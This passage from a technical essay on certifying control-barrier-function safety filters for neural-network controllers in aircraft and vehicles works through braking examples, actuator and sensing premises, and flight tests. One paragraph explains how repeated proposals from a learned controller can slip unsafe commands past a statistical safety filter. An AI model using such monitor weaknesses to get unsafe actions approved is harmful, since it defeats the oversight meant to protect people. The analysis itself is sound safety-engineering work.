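The last type is not evidence, since the implementer still has to satisfy that goal, but removing it only reduces the count to 54. Leaving out all four types with a single entry gives 51, which may be how the difference arose, though Rowanhill and colleagues do not explain it. The discrepancy matters little to the method, but an applicant using the paper as a checklist would want to know which four items were in doubt.

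Mathematics accounts for only a fifth of the entries. Much of the rest concerns whether the mathematics describes the vehicle, and nearly a quarter consists of simulation results or analysis of the simulation inputs. No type of evidence is devoted to flight testing, although "performance analysis and testing" might include some. That is understandable for an abstract architecture not tied to a particular aircraft. For a real aircraft, simulation alone would be weak evidence that the vehicle responds as the proof assumes, especially if the simulator is built on the same assumptions.

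A list like this is convenient for an authority, but a team could supply every item without noticing that the disturbance limits in one document contradict the weather assumptions in another. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore want applicants to understand the reasoning behind the evidence as they collect it. They claim that the evidence satisfies the criteria only to the extent that the arguments are strong. They also expect the list to grow as people find flaws, such as the missing buffer in the small argument for the braking vehicle.

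### Precedent, gaps and later use

Rowanhill and colleagues credit an earlier paper, Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang's *Military Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Air Vehicles with Adaptive Controllers* (2017), with demonstrating that a Simplex filter can satisfy this handbook's criteria for a simple adaptive controller.

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters in operation, so in this respect the 2017 case resembles an online-learning network more closely than a frozen network does. But a simple adaptive controller is far easier to analyse than a large network. The evidence would differ too, because it would have to cover the monitor, the backup controller and the switching rule. Rowanhill and colleagues expect their approach to work for such a filter, but with very different arguments. The precedent therefore supports the general strategy more than it supports any item on their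 list.

Their own case falls well short of what certifying an aircraft would require. They had no time to analyse several important parts of the handbook, including Sections 4 and 6, which they say relate to systems and control behaviour. These sections could matter a great deal, because a filter that changes commands also changes how the aircraft responds to them. They left the mitigation of hardware and software faults, and direct tests of the whole system in representative scenarios, to the handbook's standard methods. They list what an applicant should collect, but they did not collect it for a real vehicle.

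The paper also does not report that any authority has accepted the argument. Hobbs, a co-author, works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to fund the project, but the Air Force's technical airworthiness authority is part of a different organisation, the Life Cycle Management Center. The paper carries the standard disclaimer that its views are not the official position of the Air Force or the Department of Defense. Its clearance for public release permits publication but does not imply that the authority agrees with it.

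*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper, later makes theoretical use of the work, citing it as the link between active set invariance filters and airworthiness certification. The citation names "K. Dunlap et al.", which may confuse anyone searching for the work, because Dunlap co-wrote the companion hazard analysis but not the cited work itself.

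Wan and colleagues ask when a safety case can leave the primary controller out altogether, and identify a trap for applicants who reuse the argument with another kind of filter. Suppose a filter runs a statistical test on each proposed command and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the network may propose another command after every rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that the filter accepts at least one unsafe command in k attempts is

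1 - (1 - 0.05)^k

when every proposal is unsafe. This is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The network need not be hostile for this to happen, because repeated attempts are enough.

An ASIF avoids the problem when it has full knowledge of the state and a correct model. Its barrier condition defines the whole set of acceptable commands at once, so the number of commands the network proposes does not matter. For a filter that relies on statistical tests, the evidence list would need an extra item showing that the error rate holds for the whole set of commands the filter would accept, not just for each command separately.

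### The 2026 revision of the handbook

Rowanhill and colleagues hoped that arguments like theirs would inform later editions of the handbook, or go into an annex if the technology remained uncommon. The Air Force's treatment of multicore processors shows what this could involve. According to a draft of additional verification standards (USAF, 2022), its specialists began investigating in 2016 whether Section 15 needed changes for these processors. They decided that it needed no new criteria, but that some existing criteria needed additional standards and methods of compliance. The filter argument likewise keeps criteria 14.3.3 and 15.2.3 and changes how an applicant meets them. For learned functions, however, the October 2022 advisory offered no wording for such standards or methods and left the tailoring to each programme.

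Revision D succeeded revision C on 29 May 2026, according to the consultancy Dayton Aerospace's announcement, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). It drops the separate criterion statement, so each entry now consists of a standard and a method of compliance. The method separates the verification needed before flight testing from the verification that remains before operation. It also sorts the verification into examination, analysis, demonstration and test, and gives the number of items of each type.

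In this format, most of the evidence list would fall under analysis or examination. Proofs and simulations are analysis, and peer reviews are most naturally examination. Very little would count as a test, and a reviewer could easily see the imbalance. Most of the evidence would also come before flight testing, so the applicant would still have to decide what flights should confirm. Delay, tracking error and the response to real gusts are obvious things to measure.

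The argument based on revision C is still useful. A year before revision D was published, Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) predicted that existing contracts would stay on revision C, new ones would adopt revision D, and programmes would not be able to mix the two. It also predicted that revision D would remove most process requirements and give each standard a specific, measurable target. That could affect 15.2.3 in particular, because requiring a verification plan is largely a process requirement. A programme under a new contract would have to map the argument onto the new standards before asking an authority to accept it, but the Air Force's 2022 advice on learned functions applies to every version of the handbook.

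## Premises about the vehicle, its actuators and its computer

Apart from sensing, an invariance argument depends on six premises about the real vehicle:

- The constraint captures the hazard.
- The model and its disturbance bound cover the way the vehicle really moves.
- The actuators can deliver every command the filter sends.
- If there are several constraints, one command can satisfy them all.
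- The filter runs in time, and the vehicle stays safe between one command and the next.
- The code implements the mathematics correctly.

### The constraint

An authority has to know which points a distance is measured between, because even a constraint as simple as d ≥ 0 can miss the hazard. If engineers measure d from the centre of a vehicle that is 4 m long, the front bumper reaches the obstacle while d is still 2 m. Hobbs and colleagues use a similar constraint for two aircraft in formation, whose positions must stay at least 30 m apart. If both have a wingspan of 10 m and fly side by side, the gap between their wingtips can be as small as 20 m.

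Tests won't reveal this kind of mistake if testers judge success by the value of d. The main evidence is a hazard analysis and the authority's agreement to the constraint. Testers can add to it by recording physical outcomes, such as whether the bumper touched the obstacle.

### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

Suppose the proof assumes braking of 5 m/s² but the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². A vehicle at 20 m/s on the edge of the safe set is 40 m from the obstacle and needs 50 m to stop. It would overrun by 10 m, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Under full braking, the margin changes at the rate

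h' = -v + (v/5) × 4 = -0.2v

so it keeps shrinking although the filter is already commanding all the braking there is.

Starting well inside the safe set may not help. At 50 m, the vehicle has just enough room to stop if it immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the limit of its real brakes. But if the primary controller keeps requesting acceleration, an ASIF with α = 1 per second starts by braking at only 2.5 m/s². It reaches 4 m/s² about 1.1 seconds later, when the vehicle needs 32.7 m to stop and has 29.4 m left, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

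The proof depends on a minimum deceleration that every stop will reach, but tests cover only a sample of stops. If 59 stops in a row exceed 4 m/s², a tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops in the same conditions would too, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. Up to one stop in twenty could still fall short, so the applicant also needs a physical reason to believe the figure, such as a maintenance limit on pad wear and a rule against driving on ice. Disturbance bounds for wind and slope need the same support.

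### Commands the actuators cannot deliver

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can keep any controller within its actuator limits by clamping its output. But clamping a filter's output can undo the guarantee, so the filter's calculation has to include the limits. If the filter calculates that the vehicle must brake at 6 m/s² and the software clamps this to 5 m/s², the command no longer satisfies the barrier condition.

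In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) use an exact test of whether the actuators can satisfy a single barrier condition. They set each actuator to whichever of its limits raises the barrier function h fastest. If the condition fails even then, no permitted command satisfies it.

Limits on how fast an actuator can move also matter. Suppose the vehicle's acceleration can change by at most 10 m/s² per second, or 1 m/s² per 0.1 s cycle. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the barrier condition requires braking of 2.5 m/s². If the vehicle is accelerating at 1 m/s², the lowest acceleration it can reach in the next cycle is zero, so the filter has no acceptable command even though the brakes are strong enough. Going from coasting to full braking takes half a second, which lengthens the stop from 40 m to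 about 45 m. The safe set therefore has to depend on current braking as well as distance and speed. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses such barrier functions, which depend on both the command and the state.

Autenrieb and colleagues simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces that each took a quarter of a second to move from neutral to full deflection. The pilot's reference angle of attack was about 22 degrees, above the limit of about 14. The aircraft reached about 24 degrees without the filter and stayed within the limit at every recorded instant with it. All 2,200 optimisation problems in the run had a solution. This is encouraging for one manoeuvre, but Autenrieb and colleagues caution that finding a command now does not prove that one will exist later. The assurance argument needs a control invariant set to prove that.

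### Designing for the worst case

Delay uses up distance too. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s before the brakes respond costs 2 m. If a is now the weakest braking the vehicle will ever have and τ is the longest delay, the engineer can restore the proof with the margin

h = d - τv - v²/(2a)

provided that the vehicle does not accelerate during the delay. If it might accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs another half metre at 20 m/s. The table shows what the extra caution costs.

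| Design assumption | Distance needed at 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s | Top speed with 50 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking 5 m/s², no delay | 10 m | 40 m | 90 m | 22.4 m/s |
| Braking 4 m/s², no delay | 12.5 m | 50 m | 112.5 m | 20.0 m/s |
| Braking 4 m/s², delay 0.1 s | 13.5 m | 52 m | 115.5 m | 19.6 m/s |
| Braking 3 m/s², delay 0.1 s | 17.7 m | 68.7 m | 153 m | 17.0 m/s |

When the brakes work better than assumed, the vehicle starts braking earlier than it needs to. If it is travelling at 20 m/s, starts full braking 52 m away and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² at once, it stops 12 m short. Isaly (2023) makes the general point in *Safe Control Design for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems Using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* that overcautious bounds on uncertainty restrict the operating region more than necessary. In this example, the assumption about the brakes accounts for 10 m of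 the 12 m, so better evidence about the brakes would improve performance more than a faster computer would.

The margin also has to cover all sources of error combined. For a spacecraft approaching another object, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) adds up position error, movement during sensing and computation, tracking error and braking distance. An applicant who tests each of these separately still has to allow for all of them being large at the same time.

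### The VISTA F-16 flights

Flight tests by Singletary and colleagues show what happens to several of these premises on a real aircraft. They flew 14 test points on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, over five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. The limits covered altitude, position and load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, or g).

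The filter's model had eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. It treated the aircraft as a point mass that always moves in the direction of its nose and left out wind. The filter did not control airspeed, so the model had no equation for it. The filter commanded a roll rate and a load factor, which the aircraft's existing software turned into movements of the control surfaces.

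Engineers call this a reduced-order model because it leaves out the fast dynamics and relies on a lower-level controller to carry out the commands. This adds a premise about how closely that controller follows the commands. In the braking example, if the vehicle decelerated by up to 0.5 m/s² less than commanded, the effect would be the same as having weaker brakes.

The altitude and position limits held. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor. In a geofence test, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the forbidden area for about 25 seconds, and the filter kept the aircraft flying parallel to the boundary. In the longest test described, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to violate the geofence, the altitude floor and the load limits.

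The load factor did exceed its limits, by fractions of a g. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the filter enforced it simply by clamping the command. The model justified this because it described the load factor N by

N' = (u - N)/τ

where u is the commanded load factor and τ is here the time constant of the response. In this equation N approaches u without ever passing it, so a command within the limits keeps the load factor within them. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way and overshot. A second-order model with a typical damping ratio of 0.7, for example, overshoots by about 4.6% of the change, so a pull from 1 g to 4 g would peak at about 4.14 g. Limiting the command to 3.86 g would keep that peak just under 4 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest an added margin of this kind, or a better actuator model.

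All 14 test points were counted as successes, which is true for the commanded load factor but not for the measured one. Before the flights, an authority would have to decide which of the two the limit applies to.

The aircraft also oscillated gently near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, because the balance between the pilot's command and the backup command kept shifting. A stronger backup response would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. An engineer who replaces the pilot with a network has less reason to accept the oscillation in exchange for that control.

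The loss of airspeed is more worrying. In some tests the aircraft slowed rapidly, and no constraint covered speed. An aircraft that is too slow can lose the lift it needs for its escape manoeuvre, so a filter that protects only altitude and position can let the aircraft slow until the filter can no longer protect either. A pilot can notice the loss of speed and add power. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent it. In one combined test the pilot took over from the filter, which ended the test. Singletary and colleagues do not explain why, and the takeover may have been planned.

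Singletary and colleagues defend their simple model by citing theory and experiments in which filters based on much simpler models kept drones, quadrupeds and hopping robots safe. They say the same theory can provide practical assurances for the full aircraft, but they do not calculate the tracking error or the margin it would require. The flights therefore support the model for altitude and position in the conditions flown, but refute it for load factor. They are weak evidence of how large a gust the filter could withstand.

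Even if all 14 tests had been independent and alike, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 19% of such tests would fail. No neural network flew in any of them. Pilots who try to break the limits are a reasonable substitute, but a network could reverse its command in every cycle, much faster than a person can move a stick. This could excite the fast dynamics that the model leaves out. The first author is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

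### Satisfying several constraints at once

When braking for an obstacle could cause a collision with the car behind, one remedy is to define the safe set using a lower braking limit. If the car behind limits safe braking to 3 m/s², the engineer can use h = d - v²/6 for the obstacle. The filter then never needs to brake harder than 3 m/s², so both constraints can hold. However, the required distance at 20 m/s increases from 40 m to 66.7 m.

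Isaly argues that engineers should check for such conflicts during design. Checking one state is easy, but the safe set contains infinitely many. When the equations are polynomials and linear in the command, software can try to check the whole set at once by writing the available margin as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For linear models with a suitable arrangement of actuators, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) reduces the check for a region to linear programs, which are even easier to solve.

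An applicant should check what an invariance proof assumes about the actuators. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible when the commands affect those quantities independently. But the proof allows commands of any size, so it does not apply to brakes with a maximum force.

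A filter can also monitor the problem during operation. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that calculates in each cycle how much room is left for a command that satisfies every constraint. The filter predicts this margin one cycle ahead and uses the prediction to choose what the vehicle should try to do next. This may let the vehicle avoid a conflict between constraints, but a one-cycle prediction cannot show that no conflict will arise later.

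Some designers ensure that the solver always finds a solution by adding slack variables, which let it break a constraint at a penalty. If a car following the vehicle limits its braking to 1 m/s², a solver with slack on the obstacle constraint will command no harder braking than that and still return a solution, even if avoiding the obstacle requires more. Isaly notes that adding slack generally gives up the safety guarantee. He also describes a version that allows slack inside the safe set but keeps the conditions strict on its boundary. This version preserves invariance, but the vehicle may approach the boundary fast and need an abrupt correction. A reviewer who reads that the solver "always finds a solution" should therefore ask whether it uses slack.

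### Delays and gaps between commands

The small argument for the braking vehicle needed a buffer of a few millimetres because the computer holds each command for a whole cycle. With a large α, the vehicle can lose much more margin between checks.

Suppose α is 20 per second and the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s with h = 1 m. The barrier condition allows it to coast. In a 0.1 s cycle it covers 2 m, so h ends at -1 m, even though the command satisfied the condition when the filter checked it. With α = 1 per second, the filter would have braked at 4.75 m/s² and lost only about 0.1 m of margin.

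A short calculation gives a rule for choosing α. If h₀ and v₀ are the margin and speed at the start of a cycle, the largest permitted command makes the margin change at the rate

h' = -αh₀v/v₀

If that command does not speed the vehicle up, v/v₀ is at most 1, so the margin after a cycle of length T is at least h₀(1 - αT). The margin stays nonnegative if α is at most 1/T, which is 10 per second for a 0.1 s cycle. Commands that accelerate the vehicle, especially from rest, need a small extra buffer.

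More general methods also add a margin. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) tightens the barrier condition in every cycle enough to cover the motion until the next one. The set is then safe at all times if the tightened problem has a solution. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) and *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) build the effect of holding a command into the definition of the barrier function. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) deals with a related fault, in which the filter becomes inactive because the command drops out of the barrier condition, as happens when the braking vehicle is stationary.

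For a known delay, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* applies the filter to the vehicle's predicted state when the command takes effect. This is more precise than a fixed allowance, but it depends on the model and the assumed delay being correct. If the delay is 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m farther than predicted before the command takes effect.

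The filter must also finish its calculation before the cycle ends. General-purpose solvers repeat their calculation until the answer seems accurate enough, so the number of steps is hard to know in advance. Autenrieb and colleagues give a method for one barrier condition and n actuators. It passes through at most 2n breakpoints, which are the points where an actuator starts or stops moving. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a formula, mainly for systems that need new commands at very high rates.

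Autenrieb and colleagues compared their method with two standard solvers on 1,920 random problems that had a solution. One of the standard solvers failed on seven of them, all close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve. Even a few failures near that limit matter, because full braking is the only acceptable command on the edge of the safe set. A solver with this weakness is therefore most likely to fail when the vehicle is closest to leaving the safe set.

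With 32 actuators, the new method typically took about 0.05 milliseconds, compared with about 0.5 for the standard solvers. Autenrieb and colleagues measured these times in a desktop software package and state that the measurements do not establish a worst-case execution time. To establish one, an applicant has to analyse the compiled program on the flight processor. The applicant also has to specify what happens if the filter is late. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels at least another 2 m during each missed cycle of 0.1 s unless it is already braking, so a separate timer could apply the brakes after the first missed cycle.

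### From the formula to the code

Code can implement a correct formula incorrectly. If it converts speed from km/h to m/s twice, it treats 20 m/s as 5.6 m/s and calculates a stopping distance of 3.1 m instead of 40 m. The filter would then let the vehicle drive almost up to the obstacle at full speed. Engineers can prove that the code matches the formula, and they can compare its output with that of a separately written version. For safety-critical software, they would normally do this alongside the development process that aviation guidance such as DO-178C describes.

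Rounding is a smaller problem. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a command that narrowly violates the barrier condition can appear to satisfy it. Autenrieb and colleagues propose checking each command with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain the exact answer. The filter accepts the command only if the whole range satisfies the condition. If the check is inconclusive, the filter can try setting every actuator to its most helpful limit, which in the braking example means full braking.

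In their tests without this check, the worst violation was about 6 × 10^-12, far too small to matter physically. The check is mainly useful for distinguishing cases where the actuators cannot keep the vehicle safe from cases where they can but the solver has failed to find the command, because the two call for different responses. The check covers only the numbers the program receives, so it would not catch the speed conversion error.

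### Neural networks in orbit

Neural networks have controlled real spacecraft, although the published results provide little evidence about invariance filters. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report that a neural network steered a small satellite in orbit. The network chose where the satellite should point, and the satellite's own control system turned it. The task was to keep a sensor on target while staying at least 45 degrees away from the Sun, and the satellite kept that separation.

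Before the flight test, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added the attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Both problems violated the premises about code and timing, and a proof about the model would not have revealed either.

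Afterwards, the team reran the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions. The simulated and real attitudes usually agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences while the satellite settled after a large turn. The F-16's load factor went wrong in a similar way, when the simple model poorly described a lower-level response that mattered. The satellite results are good evidence for the ground-testing method, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues left the performance of their safety filter to a later paper.

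*LeLaR* (2025) describes another learned controller that turned a satellite in orbit. Its "Safety Cage" enforced fixed limits, chiefly on the speed of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, and each experiment could last at most 15 minutes. A separate module monitored the limits, and an operator had to reset the system after each intervention. A manual reset suits an experiment on a satellite, which can wait for help from the ground, but not an aircraft or a car.

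## Premises about sensing and state estimation

A safety filter works with an estimate of the vehicle's state, because no sensor measures the state exactly. A filter that doesn't account for estimation error can therefore keep the estimate in the safe set while the vehicle leaves it. The invariance proof holds for the real vehicle only if engineers can bound the estimation error and design the filter around that bound.

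Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) showed in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that a safety filter can fail if it ignores errors in the estimated state. They drove a Segway, which used a camera to estimate its position, at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross. With an ordinary safety filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. A filter that allowed for errors of up to 0.4 m kept both the estimate and the Segway on the safe side.

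Errors in distance and speed add up in the braking example. A Simplex filter starts full braking when the estimated distance is 40 m and the estimated speed is 20 m/s. If the vehicle is really 37 m away and moving at 21 m/s, it needs 44.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 8.4 m/s.

### Requiring safety in every possible state

The standard remedy is to choose a command that satisfies the barrier condition in every state the vehicle might be in:

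L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ -αh(x) for every x in X(y)

Here y is the measurement and X(y) is the set of states consistent with it. As with disturbances, a single command must work for every state in X(y).

Suppose the estimates are 50 m and 20 m/s, with errors of up to 3 m and 1 m/s. In the worst case the vehicle is 47 m away at 21 m/s, so the margin is 47 - 21²/10 = 2.9 m instead of the 10 m calculated from the estimates. The barrier condition is strictest in this state, so checking it here covers every other state within the error limits. The table shows the effect of different error limits, with α = 1 per second.

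| Distance error up to | Speed error up to | Worst-case margin | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 7.0 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 2.9 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1 m/s | 0.9 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | -1.4 m | 5.3 m/s² (impossible) |

At this speed, an extra 1 m/s of speed error reduces the margin by more than 4 m, so a better speed sensor may help more than a better rangefinder. In the last row, no permitted command satisfies the condition in every possible state. Full braking is still the right response because it is the safest command in each of those states.

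Checking every state is harder with a complicated model. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proposed checking only the estimate x̂ and adding a penalty for the error:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u - (A + B‖u‖) ≥ -αh(x̂)

If the error is at most ε, then A is ε times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of L_f h and αh, and B is ε times the Lipschitz constant of L_g h. Each function's values at the estimate and at the true state differ by at most its constant times ε, so a command that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. The penalty grows with the size of the command because the error also makes the command's effect uncertain. If such a command always exists, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function.

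The penalty can be much too cautious. In the braking example, combining the distance and speed errors into a single bound, ε = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2, raises the required braking to about 8 m/s², even if the Lipschitz constants cover only speeds up to 21 m/s. The brakes can deliver 5 m/s², and checking every state shows that 4.3 m/s² is enough. Bounding the two errors separately reduces the requirement to 4.8 m/s². A barrier function that works with perfect sensing may therefore fail this test. Dean and colleagues also use the test in reverse to calculate how accurate the sensing must be in each state, which gives engineers a specification for the sensors.

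The Lipschitz constants need evidence too. Cosner and colleagues estimated some of theirs by sampling states in simulation and taking the largest gradient. The true maximum could lie between the samples, so an applicant would need a proof or an extra margin.

### Using earlier measurements

Set-membership estimation uses earlier measurements to reduce the set of possible states. The estimator calculates where the vehicle could have moved since the last reading and discards the states that the new reading rules out. Suppose the vehicle was between 47 and 53 m away, moving at 19 to 21 m/s, and braked at exactly 4 m/s² for one second. It travelled 17 to 19 m, so it is now 28 to 36 m away. A new reading of 34 m, accurate to within 3 m, puts it between 31 and 37 m away. The true distance must lie in both ranges, so it is between 31 and 36 m, and the filter can plan for 31 m instead of 28 m.

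This result is certain as long as the limits on sensor and model errors always hold. If no state satisfies all the limits, at least one of them must be wrong. An applicant should specify what the vehicle does in that case, such as switching to a backup that does not rely on the suspect sensor.

### When the safe direction is unclear

Braking is simple because more braking is always safer. Steering is harder because a robot approaching a post can pass it on the left or the right, and a turn that is safe from one possible position may cause a collision from another. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that in this situation, filters that check every possible state tend to make the robot hesitate, while filters that add a penalty at the estimated state tend to allow collisions as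 the estimation error grows.

Each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights. With large errors, the ordinary filter allowed collisions in 17.7% of flights and a filter with an adaptive penalty in 15.7%. A filter that checked the whole set had no collisions, but 2% of its flights did not reach the goal in time. It also took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with about 0.5 milliseconds for the ordinary filter.

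Their own compromise uses the worst case for the drift but only the estimate for the effect of the command. It had no collisions and took 2.3 milliseconds. They also provide a check that can prove a command safe in every possible state after the filter has chosen it. But when the filter makes the smallest change that its condition allows, it has no slack left, so the check fails if the command would be any less effective elsewhere in the set of possible states. In the braking example, the filter brakes at 4.5 m/s², which is enough in every possible state, but the check cannot confirm this. An applicant would do better to test the full barrier condition over the whole set for the chosen command.

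The team also tested a faster version of the filter, which has a learned penalty and no formal guarantee, on a four-legged robot. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the team added a 15 cm sideways error. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials with this filter and in seven of ten with an ordinary one. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur with the ordinary filter about one time in ten.

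### When a neural network supplies the estimate

Many vehicles use a neural network that nobody can verify to estimate their position from camera images. The invariance proof then depends on that network's error, even though it does not depend on the primary controller. An authority could reasonably require the network to meet the assurance level that ASTM F3269-21 sets for the components that use its output.

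In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) point out that the errors of perception networks can be heavily biased and depend on the vehicle's state. Averaging many readings does not remove such errors. A low average error is not enough either, because the invariance proof needs a limit on the error that holds in every state.

Dean and colleagues use a bound of the form

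error ≤ Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the present state, and L and σ are constants for the learning method and its data. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term, but with no examples nearby there is no bound at all. They connect this formula to a result that holds with high probability for one class of learning methods.

The approach was tested on a simulated Segway, with an estimator trained on 800 labelled images. The filter was designed for an error of at most 0.2, but the error reached 0.201 during the run. The Segway stayed safe even though the premise was briefly false. The result shows that a limit chosen from data can fail in use.

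In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) also assume a bound on perception error, and note that finite data can provide a bound that holds with high probability. Sun and colleagues build a set that contains the true state with high probability, then look for a controller that is safe for every state in the set. The search can fail if the perception system gives the same output for very different states. In that case, their method lists the outputs responsible, so an applicant can see where to improve the sensors or restrict operation.

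### What a statistical bound does to the guarantee

An invariance proof covers all future times, but a statistical bound usually covers one estimate at a time. Suppose the set of possible states contains the true state with 99.9% probability in each cycle. At ten cycles per second, the filter uses 36,000 estimates an hour, and the true state would be outside the set for about 36 of them.

At ten images per second, an hour contains 36,000 cycles, and summing the probability of such a miss over them bounds the hourly probability. Keeping that bound below 10^-9 requires a probability below about 2.8 × 10^-14 per cycle. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 10^14 independent images without a miss, or 3 billion hours, the same testing time the filter was supposed to avoid.

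A miss doesn't always cause an accident, because the vehicle may have margin to spare and the next estimate may be better. But camera errors often persist. Low sun might degrade a network's estimates for several seconds, long enough for the vehicle to use up its margin. An applicant therefore needs evidence about how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

With a statistical bound, the claim "the vehicle never leaves the safe set" becomes "the probability that it leaves during this period is at most p". Wan and colleagues express the limit as

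P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the estimated set at any time during the period. ε_t is the probability that the filter's check at step t approves a command that is unsafe for some state in that set, and η is the probability that the design-time safety case fails. If the check is an exact calculation, every ε_t is zero. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only for the state estimate.

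A single bound on the probability of estimation error over the whole period is preferable to a bound for each cycle, because the sum of the per-cycle bounds grows with time. Statistical methods for such bounds exist, but applying them to a moving vehicle requires further assumptions about its sensors and motion. The bound must also cover all the state variables together. If distance and speed each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, both intervals contain the true values only about 90% of the time. With 13 such variables, all the intervals do so only about 51% of the time.

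The bound must also hold whatever the primary controller does. Suppose engineers measure camera errors while one controller keeps the aircraft near the middle of the runway. A retrained controller might steer closer to the edge, where the camera is less accurate. The old error rate would no longer apply, and the safety case would depend on the primary controller again.

### Run-time assurance under partial observation

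Wan and colleagues prove two theorems about what a filter can guarantee when it cannot observe the full state. They assume that every command goes through the filter and that a design-time safety case covers the vehicle and its backup controller. They also make a technical assumption about probabilities that holds whenever the number of possible commands is finite.

Under the first theorem, the worst-case probability that the vehicle carries out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set of commands the filter would approve contains any unsafe command. A command is "unsafe" here if the safety case does not cover it, so carrying it out might not cause an accident. The worst case is a primary controller that knows the true state and chooses the worst approved command, so the resulting limit holds for any controller.

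The second theorem limits how useful a filter can be when its sensors cannot distinguish two states. Consider a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. Let r be the probability that the filter approves it where it is unsafe, and m the probability that the filter refuses it where it is safe. Then

r + m + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the available data distinguish the states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.

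For example, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s can coast for now if the obstacle is 60 m away, but must brake fully if it is 40 m away. In thick fog, both distances may produce the same images, so δ = 0. If a filter allows coasting at 40 m no more than 1% of the time, it must then refuse coasting at 60 m at least 99% of the time. If the images differ enough for δ to be 0.3, the filter must still refuse coasting at 60 m at least 69% of the time.

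A better filter cannot avoid this trade-off with the same data. Designers can rule out one of the states in advance, allow only commands that are safe in both, or hand control to the backup. Each option can keep the vehicle safe but may make it slower or less useful. Wan and colleagues report no experiments, so their work supports the logic of the argument but provides no evidence about the error rates of real sensors.

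### The taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives an early worked example from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. The network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft has to stay on the runway or taxiway without stopping unnecessarily.

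Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements over time and is normally the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements and takes over if both of the others are unavailable.

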